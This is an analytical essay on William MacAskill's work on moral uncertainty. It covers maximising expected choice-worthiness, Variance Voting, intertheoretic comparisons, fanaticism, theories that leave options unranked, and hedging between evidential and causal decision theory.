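### When the units do not match

Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. MacAskill takes from Toby Ord a case in which a person has 50% credence in each and can bring about one of three populations:

| Option | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
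|---|---|---|
| A: N people at 100 | 100 | 100N |
| B: 10N people at 99 | 99 | 990N |
| C: 1,000N people at 1 | 1 | 1,000N |

No single exchange rate between average and total wellbeing makes B the best choice both when N is 1 and when N is 10,000, even though B looks like the right compromise whatever N is, because it is 99% as good as the best option on both theories. Suppose one unit of average wellbeing is worth M units of total wellbeing. B then beats A only if M is below 890N, and it beats C only if M is above about 0.102N. So M must be below 890 when N is 1, but above 1,020 when N is 10,000.

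The thesis gets this arithmetic wrong. It compares N = 1 with N = 1,000 and finds that M must be below 10 in the first case and above 111 in the second. The correct limits are 890 and 102, so an M of 500 would work for both. The argument still holds, because with a large enough population no single M meets both limits.

MacAskill and colleagues leave the calculation out of their 2020 book without correcting it. They quote a related argument from Brian Hedden, in which one unit of average wellbeing counts the same as one unit of total wellbeing. On that assumption, MEC recommends increasing the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, even if this halves average happiness, unless the decision-maker is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism.

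In another of MacAskill's cases, a man is unsure whether only pleasure has value, only objective goods such as friendship do, or both do. He is certain that if both do, no amount of one can be weighed against any amount of the other. Suppose pleasure is worth the same whether or not objective goods also have value, and objective goods are worth the same whether or not pleasure does. Any comparison between the pleasure-only view and the objective-goods-only view would then give him a rate for trading pleasure against objective goods when both have value, and he is certain that no such rate exists.

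### Giving theories an equal say

In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best available option as equally good, and every theory's worst as equally bad. Suppose one theory gives options A, B and C scores of 10, 9 and 0, and an equally likely theory gives them 0, 90 and 100. Lockhart's rule rescales the second set to 0, 9 and 10. B then averages 9, while A and C each average 5. The Borda Rule would rank all three options equally, because it ignores how much better one option is than another.

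Lockhart compared his rule to counting every voter's ballot equally. Andrew Sepielli objected that the rule was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance between the best option and the average one. He also pointed out that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. MacAskill agrees that fairness cannot show how theories compare. But if two theories are not comparable, there is no fact about which has higher stakes, and he thinks a decision rule should then favour neither, which he calls the principle of equal say.

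MacAskill argues that giving theories equal ranges does not give them equal influence. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying, and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people to live in agony to saving ten billion lives. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie must then tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were only one in 100 million.

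MacAskill instead proposes Variance Voting, which rescales incomparable theories to have the same variance and then applies MEC. Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, so it depends on every option, not only the two extremes. If one theory scores four options 10, 10, 0 and 0, and another scores them 10, 5, 5 and 0, their ranges are equal, but the first has twice the variance because all its options are at the extremes. Variance Voting therefore shrinks the first theory's differences relative to the second's.

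Sophie's case is weaker evidence for this change than it seems, because it is an objection only to equalising ranges over all possible options. Lockhart equalised them only over the options at hand. If Sophie can only lie or tell the truth, his version gives both theories the same range over those two options, so her 99% credence in utilitarianism prevails.

MacAskill also doesn't show that Variance Voting would let Sophie lie to save a family of four. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all possible options. The gap between a permitted and a forbidden option is then two standard deviations (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). If one standard deviation on the utilitarian theory is worth more than about 200 lives, Variance Voting still forbids the lie, even though Sophie has only 1% credence in absolutism. That seems quite possible, since the utilitarian scale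 runs to ten billion lives.

The more general case for Variance Voting consists of two arguments based on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt. The first treats a theory's influence as a distance. With two options, one can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are its scores for those options. Theories that score both options equally lie on a diagonal line and never affect the decision. The farther a theory is from this line, the more it can affect the decision, so giving theories equal influence means putting them at equal distances from the line. A theory's straight-line distance from the line is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so equal distances require equal variances. The argument also works for any finite number of options.

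This argument depends on how one measures distance. Adding up the differences along each axis, as when walking through a grid of streets, gives a rule that equalises the average distance from the median option. MacAskill admits that he has no decisive reason to prefer the straight-line measure. He, Cotton-Barratt and Ord later published the full proofs in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), where they add that a third measure, which counts only the largest difference, gives a rule that equalises ranges. So the first argument alone cannot rule out equalising ranges, the approach that Variance Voting was meant to replace.

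The second argument draws on voting power, which is a voter's chance of deciding an election if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. MacAskill thinks one should also count how much better the outcome is, according to a theory, when that theory decides it, because deciding a choice about a pinprick matters less than deciding one about a million deaths. A tiny increase in credence in any theory should then bring the same expected gain, measured on that theory's rescaled numbers. Cotton-Barratt proved that only equal variances achieve this.

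Ignoring the size of the gain leads to a different rule, which equalises the average difference between pairs of options. Counting the gain seems right, because cardinal theories include its size. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer equalising variance because it is the only method that both arguments can support.

### Which options should count?

One can calculate the variance over all possible options or only over those available in a given decision. In the thesis, MacAskill tentatively chooses all possible options, as he does for the Borda Rule. Using only the available options can make a person's choices cyclical from one decision to the next and dependent on options she would never choose. He also thinks giving theories an equal say makes most sense across all decisions.

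This method is hard to apply because nobody knows where saving a family ranks among everything anyone could possibly do. MacAskill replies that he is describing what makes a choice appropriate, and that people may need a simpler method in practice. The distinction is reasonable, but it fits badly with the start of the thesis. He argued there that norms for moral uncertainty must exist partly because Susan, the doctor with three patients, cannot use the advice "do what is right", but she could not use a variance over all possible options either.

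In their 2020 book, MacAskill and colleagues reverse the thesis's choice, again tentatively, partly because people can at least roughly survey the options in front of them. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord keep the thesis's position in a paper published the same year. They point out that a decision about lying can be trivial for a utilitarian but grave for a Kantian, and that rescaling each decision separately removes this difference.

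The population case supports the book's position. If we rescale over only the three available populations, B wins for every value of N. Rescaling over all possible options sets a single exchange rate between the theories, so it cannot give the verdict MacAskill found intuitive.

An argument by Gustafsson supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose you have 50% credence in each of two theories, and a new paper is about to raise your credence in one of them to 60%. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other. If you cannot compare the theories, all you know is that they disagree and that one is more likely. Whichever theory the paper supports, you should take the risky option according to My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, the Borda Rule, Lockhart's rule and Variance Voting over the available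 options.

Before you read the paper, though, there is a 60% chance that it will support the first theory if that theory is true. The expected value of that plan on the first theory is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and it is the same on the second. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 on both, so the plan is certainly worse, whichever theory is true. Committing yourself in advance to a better plan would avoid this, but Gustafsson objects that you would then have to ignore new moral evidence. In a second, more complex example, he gets the same result without letting the stakes depend on what the paper says.

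MEC avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. Variance Voting over all possible options also fixes a rate, so the argument supports the thesis's version over the book's. But Gustafsson does not accept that version. Theories with no upper or lower limit may have no defined variance unless one first assigns sizes to the options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord base those sizes on the credences a person would have before seeing any evidence, and Gustafsson finds it implausible that those credences should determine what she ought to do now.

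### Combining different kinds of theory

Many people will have some credence in merely ordinal theories, some in comparable cardinal theories, and some in cardinal theories that are not comparable with any others. MacAskill used to handle such mixtures in stages. A person would first apply MEC within each comparable group, then combine the results with the incomparable cardinal theories by Variance Voting, and finally bring in the ordinal theories by the Borda Rule. He gave up this method because of the following case, in which T2 and T3 are comparable:

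| Theory | Credence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| T1 (merely ordinal) | 4/9 | A, then B, then C |
| T2 (cardinal) | 2/9 | A = 20, B = 10, C = 0 |
| T3 (cardinal) | 3/9 | A = 0, B = 10, C = 20 |

In the first stage, T3 outweighs T2, so the two together rank C first. That ranking has their combined credence of 5/9, which outweighs T1, so C wins. Now suppose the person rules out T2, leaving 4/7 credence in T1 and 3/7 in T3. A then wins. Since A is the best option according to T2, losing confidence in T2 has led to a better result by T2's standards, which violates Updating Consistency.

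The mistake is that T2's support for A disappears after the first stage. MacAskill's new one-step procedure gives the Borda scores of ordinal theories the same variance as the scores of incomparable cardinal theories. It rescales each comparable group as a whole to preserve the differences in stakes within the group. The person then applies MEC to all the rescaled scores at once. In this case, A wins both before and after she rules out T2. The procedure works only if the method for ordinal theories gives each option a score, which is a further reason to prefer the Borda Rule to Condorcet methods.

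MacAskill and colleagues report Christian Tarsney's objection that the same problem returns when a person is also uncertain about the facts. Suppose T2 and T3 are really one theory, which gives the first set of values if a certain fact holds and the second set if it does not. If one averages over the facts before rescaling, C comes out best again, but ruling out the fact makes A best. They suggest averaging over facts and theories together. The drawback is that they must then apply expected utility even to moral theories that reject it.

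Tarsney calls the general difficulty the problem of structural diversity. One response is to add structure to the simpler theories, as the one-step procedure does by giving rankings a variance. Another is to reduce every theory to a ranking, which loses information. A third is to combine the theories in stages, which Tarsney tentatively favours in *Vive la Différence?* as the least bad approach. Anyone who adopts it has to accept results like the one that led MacAskill to abandon it.

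Bargaining does not require a common unit. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine each theory as a party to a negotiation. They measure each theory's gain from an option against what would happen without a deal, weight the gains by credence, and choose the option with the largest product. Changing a theory's unit multiplies every product by the same factor, so the same option wins. In the population case, suppose that without a deal a coin toss decides between A and C. Only B is better than the coin toss on both theories, whatever N is. But the result can depend on what happens without a deal, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that MEC is the better approach. In the moral parliament described by Newberry and Ord, delegates could also trade concessions across many decisions, but one would need to specify the parliament's rules to know what it would decide.

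### What makes a comparison true?

These methods are for theories that are not comparable. When theories are comparable, something must make the comparison true. On what MacAskill calls structural accounts, it is the pattern of each theory's scores, such as their range or variance. Variance Voting would then describe how theories really compare. He objects that this gives the wrong result for two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. Human welfare seems to be worth the same on both, but a structural account has to make it worth less on the second, to offset the value of the animals.

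MacAskill adds the case of Meursault, who gradually loses his moral beliefs. Meursault decides first that art has no value in itself, then that other people give him no reasons to act, and finally that his own happiness is worthless. At each step, he seems to believe that less has value. On a structural account, however, his happiness would matter more each time he gave up something else, then suddenly not matter at all.

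MacAskill's other objection is that a theory can have an amplified version, with the same structure but with every difference in choice-worthiness larger by the same factor. Suppose Sophie thinks that everyone's welfare matters, but that her relationships make the welfare of her friends and family matter more. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She may decide that relationships add nothing, so that her family matters only as much as strangers do, which MacAskill calls Benthamite utilitarianism. Or she may decide that she is related to everyone in the way that counts, so that strangers matter as much as her family always did, which he calls kinship utilitarianism. Both theories rank all options the same way and agree on the ratios between differences in choice-worthiness, but more is at stake under kinship utilitarianism.

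MacAskill gives several reasons to think the two theories really differ. Disappointment would be fitting if Sophie adopted the Benthamite view, and a new sense of connection if she adopted the kinship view. Killing a stranger is wrong on both views because it reduces welfare, but on the kinship view it is also wrong because it betrays a relationship. This difference in explanation doesn't show that the wrong is greater on one view. MacAskill says that committing two wrongs is worse than committing one of them. That is plausible within a single theory, but a defender of structural accounts can deny that it holds between theories.

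Common-ground accounts, proposed by Jacob Ross and Sepielli, compare theories by finding a difference between two options on which the theories agree. MacAskill tests the approach with utilitarianism and a form of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length. A drug would give each of two people nine more years. Both theories imply that saving both people is twice as good as saving one, so one might treat the value of saving one as the same on each theory. If the people are 16, saving one is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so the exchange rate is 9 to 1. If they are 64, saving one is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism, so the rate is about 16.5 to 1. The account therefore contradicts itself, and Sepielli withdrew it for this reason.

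Ross also suggested inferring the relative stakes from judgments about what it is appropriate to do. Suppose a person has 10% credence in one theory and 90% in another, and the two conflict. If she should follow the first, its stakes must be at least nine times as high. MacAskill replies that this reverses the explanation, since we judge that she should follow the less likely theory only because we already think its stakes are higher.

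MacAskill's own account proposes a universal scale of choice-worthiness, by analogy with absolutism about mass. Absolutists think that each object has its own mass, which explains how its mass relates to that of other objects, so a world with every mass doubled would be a different world. Their opponents think that facts about mass are only relations between objects, so the doubling would change nothing. MacAskill likewise thinks that each option has its own amount of choice-worthiness, on a scale that is the same whichever theory is true. One can therefore compare how choice-worthy an act would be if utilitarianism were true with how choice-worthy it would be if Kant were right.

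On this account, there are infinitely many versions of utilitarianism, each with different stakes, and a person has to decide how much credence to give each one. MacAskill advises changing one's beliefs as little as possible. If Sophie becomes a utilitarian because it is the simpler theory, she should adopt the Benthamite version. If she becomes one because she finds it arbitrary whom she is close to, she should adopt the kinship version.

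Gustafsson objects that this still leaves an arbitrary choice between versions of a theory. Even with a universal scale, the usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to prefer one version to another with twice the stakes. MacAskill's advice helps Sophie because she starts from a view that already has a scale, but it doesn't determine what that scale should have been. Two people could end up with different versions simply because they started from different views.

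MacAskill does not think anyone should be certain of the universal scale. He agrees that it makes a very strong claim, that amounts of choice-worthiness are the same in every world that might be actual for all a person knows, including worlds where her moral theories are false. He advises giving most of one's credence to the universal scale and the rest to the view that theories are incomparable. Comparisons under the first view use the scale, the second view calls for Variance Voting, and the one-step procedure combines the two. Variance Voting therefore affects the decisions of anyone with doubts about the scale, even when the theories seem easy to compare.

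## Does the method survive extreme and incomplete theories, and where else does it apply?

Even when theories are cardinal and comparable, MEC faces what MacAskill calls the problem of fanaticism. A theory with infinite stakes seems to settle every choice, however unlikely the theory is, because infinity multiplied by a tiny credence is still infinity.

### Doug's Lie

Doug can save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. He is almost certain of utilitarianism, on which saving the ten has a value of 10 and the harm from the lie has a value of −0.1, so lying is better by 9.9. But he has a very small credence in an absolutist theory on which no consequences can ever justify a lie. If lying is infinitely bad on that theory, then lying has an expected choice-worthiness of negative infinity, and under the method Doug must let the ten people die.

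Very large finite stakes cause a similar problem. Suppose someone gives a one-in-a-billion chance to the view that a bacterium has a billionth of the value of a human. There are about 10³¹ bacteria, so in expectation they matter as much as 10 trillion humans.

Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting the result or holding that a rational person has at most an infinitesimal credence in such theories. MacAskill rejects both. Zero credence would mean that no evidence could change Doug's mind, yet it should change if everyone else came to accept absolutism after long reflection. An infinitesimal credence also seems overconfident, since Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe arguably held absolutist views. Accepting the result doesn't help either, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an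 expected value of negative infinity, so MEC can't rank them.

MacAskill's main reply is that empirical uncertainty raises the same problem. Everyone should give at least some probability to an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, so ordinary expected utility theory seems to require everyone to go to church. He thinks that no wholly satisfactory solution exists, but that whatever works best for empirical uncertainty will also work best for moral uncertainty.

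Showing that expected utility theory has the same problem supports his claim that people should treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't tell Doug what to do. A solution for empirical uncertainty also might not work for moral uncertainty. Ignoring extremely small probabilities could deal with far-fetched empirical possibilities, but a reasonable person could have 1% credence in absolutism, which is too high to ignore on those grounds.

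MacAskill also has a reply specific to moral uncertainty. He argues that infinite values misrepresent absolutism, because if every lie were infinitely bad, two lies would be no worse than one. He instead gives each option two numbers, and the second matters only when options tie on the first. Under absolutism, lying scores (−0.1, 10), where −0.1 represents the wrong of the lie and 10 represents the ten lives.

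The result then depends on how one compares the theories. If they agree about the value of saving lives, utilitarian values belong on the second level, and Doug must not lie. If they agree about how bad a lie is, utilitarian values belong on the first. MacAskill finds it more plausible that they agree about lives, but he suggests that Doug give some credence to each comparison:

| Theory | Doug's credence | Value of lying, first level | Value of lying, second level |
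|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, if the theories agree about lives | 98.5% | 0 | 9.9 |
| Utilitarianism, if they agree about lies | 0.5% | 9.9 | 0 |
| Absolutism | 1% | −0.1 | 10 |

Not lying scores zero on both levels, whichever theory is true. On the first level, the case for lying (0.005 × 9.9 = 0.0495) outweighs the case against it (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001), so Doug should lie.

This is the intuitive verdict, but Doug reaches it for a strange reason. His 98.5% credence in the first version of utilitarianism has no effect. He is permitted to lie only because he has 0.5% credence in a version with even higher stakes than absolutism. A small change in his credences would also reverse the verdict. If he moved 0.05% of his credence from absolutism to an amplified version of it, on which everything matters a thousand times as much, the case against lying would rise to about 0.051, and he would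 have to let the ten people die.

### Theories that leave options unranked

MEC also breaks down when a theory does not rank the options at all. Ross defines nihilism as the view that no option is better than, worse than or equal to any other. A theory on which all options are equally good adds the same amount to each option and so never affects a decision, but under nihilism the options have no value to add. An average with an undefined term is undefined, so MEC gives no guidance to anyone with any credence above zero in nihilism, a problem MacAskill calls infectious incomparability.

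Less extreme theories have the same effect. Suppose a theory recognises two values and never allows trade-offs between them. If one option has any chance of producing more of the first value but less of the second than another option, the average is again undefined.

Ross argued that a person can ignore nihilism because of dominance, the principle that she should choose A over B if some theory she takes seriously ranks A higher and none ranks B higher. Suppose on one theory it is better to send a runaway trolley left. Nihilism gives no reason to send it right, so the reason to send it left is unopposed.

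MacAskill shows that this principle can lead in a circle. In his example, the leader of a world government has three options:

- A: limit the population and use natural resources moderately. One billion people live at welfare level 4 and one billion at level 2, with moderate damage to the environment.
- B: limit the population and preserve resources. Two billion people live at level 2, with no damage.
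- C: preserve resources without limiting the population. Five billion people live at level 2 and five billion at level 1.

The leader has credence in three theories, each of which ranks only one pair:

| Theory | What has value | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Average welfare, comparing only populations of equal size | A above B |
| T2 | Average welfare and the environment, with no trade-offs | B above C |
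| T3 | Total welfare and equality, with no trade-offs | C above A |

Under Ross's principle, the leader should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In correspondence, Ross narrowed the principle to cases where no theory gives any reason against A, and accepted the cycles that remained. MacAskill replies that the principle looks plausible only because it resembles a safer one, which requires the other theories to rank A and B equally. In his example, Abraham is better off than Bethenel whenever both are alive, but it doesn't follow that Abraham has the better life, because Bethenel lives longer and has more welfare in total.

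Another approach is to fill in a theory's missing rankings in every possible way, and to prefer an option only if it comes out better every time. MacAskill tests this on Terry, who has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in nihilism, and who can save a billion people or let them die. One way of filling in nihilism makes letting them die as valuable as saving a trillion people. Even at 1% credence, that outweighs utilitarianism, so the approach still gives Terry no guidance.

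MacAskill proposes changing the order of the steps. Terry first applies a theory of rational choice to each moral theory separately, asking what it would be rational to do if that theory were true. If nihilism were true, either option would be rationally permissible. She then combines the results. She is 99% sure that she should save the people and 1% sure that she may do either, so she should save them.

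MacAskill's solution leads to cyclical choices across situations. Offered one pair at a time, the world leader would still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because in each pair one theory favours an option and the other two permit both. MacAskill accepts this, and his solution works only if it can be rational to choose in this way. This is awkward because he argued against My Favourite Option partly on the grounds that a trader could exploit the cycles it produces. The advantage of his method over Ross's is that it also covers theories with conflicting values, which give reasons on both sides.

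In their 2020 book, MacAskill and colleagues return to filling in the missing rankings, but they treat each completed version of a theory as incomparable with the person's other theories and rescale it to equal variance. They argue that a theory with 0.01% credence then can't block the utilitarian verdict, however one completes that theory. But someone with 60% credence in nihilism and 40% in utilitarianism would get no guidance, because one way to complete nihilism reverses the utilitarian ranking and outweighs it. Under the thesis's method, she could still ignore nihilism.

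### Uncertainty about decision theory

The thesis also applies the method to uncertainty about decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and nothing if he expected her to take both.

Evidential decision theory favours taking one box, because that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory favours taking both, because that causes the best outcome, since her choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. Robert Nozick had suggested giving weight to both theories, and MacAskill argues that the weights should be a person's credences in them, as in MEC. The stakes are easier to compare here than between moral theories, because the two decision theories agree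 in most ordinary cases.

He supports this with two variants. In one, the opaque box may hold a wish that saves a million children and the clear box holds a stick of gum, so taking both seems a mistake. In the other, the clear box also holds such a wish, and the gum comes with the wish in the opaque box, so taking only one box seems a mistake. Neither decision theory gives both verdicts, but a person who hedges between the two theories would reach both.

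In the original problem, MacAskill values $1,000 for certain about as much as a 1% chance of $1 million, so for him the stakes are about 99 times as high on the evidential theory as on the causal one. Even 2% credence in the evidential theory is then enough to favour taking one box, because the weighted stakes are 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 for taking one box and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for taking both.

This undermines the intuitive argument for evidential decision theory, because a person could feel inclined to take one box while being almost sure of the causal theory. A fairer test would make the stakes equal for both theories. Suppose the opaque box holds $20 or nothing and the clear box holds $10. Taking one box is better by $10 on the evidential theory, and taking both is better by $10 on the causal one. MacAskill, who used to be a committed one-boxer, has almost no inclination to take one box here.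 He concludes that intuition supports only a small credence in the evidential theory. His reaction is weak evidence because it comes from one person, though it goes against his earlier view.

Defenders of evidential decision theory also point out that people who take one box predictably end up richer. MacAskill answers with a case in which Sophie has 51% credence in the evidential theory and treats her own choice as evidence about which theory is true. Taking one box is worth 2 million lives on both theories. Taking both is worth 1 million on the evidential theory and 3 million on the causal one. With her present credences, taking both is worth 1.98 million, so she should take one box. But taking both would raise her credence in the causal theory to 60%. An evidential approach to her uncertainty requires her to use that figure, which makes taking both worth 2.2 million, so she takes both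 and predictably saves fewer people. This counts against the evidential approach to uncertainty about decision theories, but it counts against evidential decision theory itself only if the same approach is right at both levels, which MacAskill finds plausible but does not prove.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, use the same kind of hedging but give very different practical advice. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the person to take only that box. The stakes are 8.8 times as high on the evidential theory as on the causal one. If she has 1% credence in the evidential theory, its stakes would have to be another 11.25 times as high before she should take only the opaque box.

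However, the universe probably contains many similar people facing similar choices, and her choice is evidence of what they will do. The lives they could save add to the stakes on the evidential theory, but not on the causal theory, because she has no effect on those people. If her taking one box is evidence that each of them is just one percentage point more likely to do the same, 1,025 such people are enough to tip the balance toward taking one box.

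MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an altruist should typically follow evidential decision theory even if she is much more confident in the causal theory. This is consistent with MacAskill's arguments in the thesis that the evidential theory deserves little credence. But if he and his colleagues are right, those arguments would rarely change what an altruist should do.

"The Evidentialist's Wager" leaves open whether hedging is rational, partly because it has no answer to the regress problem. The thesis includes an example in which the best option alternates forever as one moves up the levels of uncertainty. The wager also resembles fanaticism. In an infinite universe, on one leading way of comparing infinite amounts of value, any credence above zero in the evidential theory is enough for the wager to work. Anyone who thinks Doug should lie has reason to be wary of that result.

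### What is moral philosophy worth?

Decision analysts value information by how much they expect it to improve a choice. MacAskill extends this method from facts to moral questions. He imagines a foundation with $2.25 billion, which can either prevent 1.5 million deaths from malaria, at $1,500 each, or spare a billion chickens from factory farming. Its leader is 99% sure that helping chickens has no value. She has 1% credence that sparing one chicken is worth a tenth as much as saving a human life. In expectation, helping the chickens is worth 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 billion = 1 million lives, which is less than 1.5 million, so she should fund malaria prevention.

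Now suppose she could find out for certain. There is a 99% chance that she would still choose malaria and gain nothing. There is a 1% chance she would learn that helping the chickens is worth 100 million lives, and switching would gain 98.5 million. The information is therefore worth 0.01 × 98.5 million = 985,000 lives, or about $1.48 billion at $1,500 a life. If she had to pay for it out of her budget, she should be willing to spend up to about 40% of the money. (The thesis prints $1.4 billion and 38%.)

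This result depends on the 1% credence and the one-tenth value. If sparing a chicken were worth a hundredth of a life, the information would be worth only 85,000 lives. At a thousandth it would be worth nothing, because fighting malaria would be the better choice whatever the research found. The result also assumes that research would bring certainty. MacAskill agrees that real research only shifts credences, so his figure is an upper limit. Research that raised the leader's credence from 1% to 1.4% would not change her decision, because sparing chickens becomes the better choice only above 1.5%.

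He makes a similar argument for keeping options open. Suppose someone is 80% confident that adding a person to the world is bad and 20% confident that it is equally good. If 2 × 10¹⁴ people could live in the future, human extinction looks better in expectation. But if 300 years of research would settle the question, waiting for the answer would lose an expected 2.4 × 10¹⁰ lives' worth of value and gain an expected 4 × 10¹³. Waiting is better only if people would act on the answer, even if it were that humanity should end.

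### A warning about practical conclusions

Other philosophers had used moral uncertainty to argue for vegetarianism and against abortion. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, warns that they and others drew such conclusions "too simplistically". One reason is that moral questions interact. If a vegetarian diet costs an extra $1.53 a week, it costs about $3,200 over 40 years, and that money could do as much good as saving a life in a poor country. So a person who is unsure about eating animals also has to consider what she owes the poor.

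The foundation example leaves out an interaction of this kind. If sparing one chicken from a factory farm is worth a tenth as much as saving a human life, saving a person who causes more than ten chickens to live on factory farms does more harm than good. The value of preventing malaria therefore also depends on whether chickens matter.

MacAskill's other reason is that people can reasonably compare theories in different ways, and the choice of comparison can decide the result. One response is to give each comparison some credence and let the one with the highest stakes prevail, as Doug did. MacAskill finds this somewhat plausible, but he worries that following a high-stakes comparison despite having very little credence in it may itself be fanatical.
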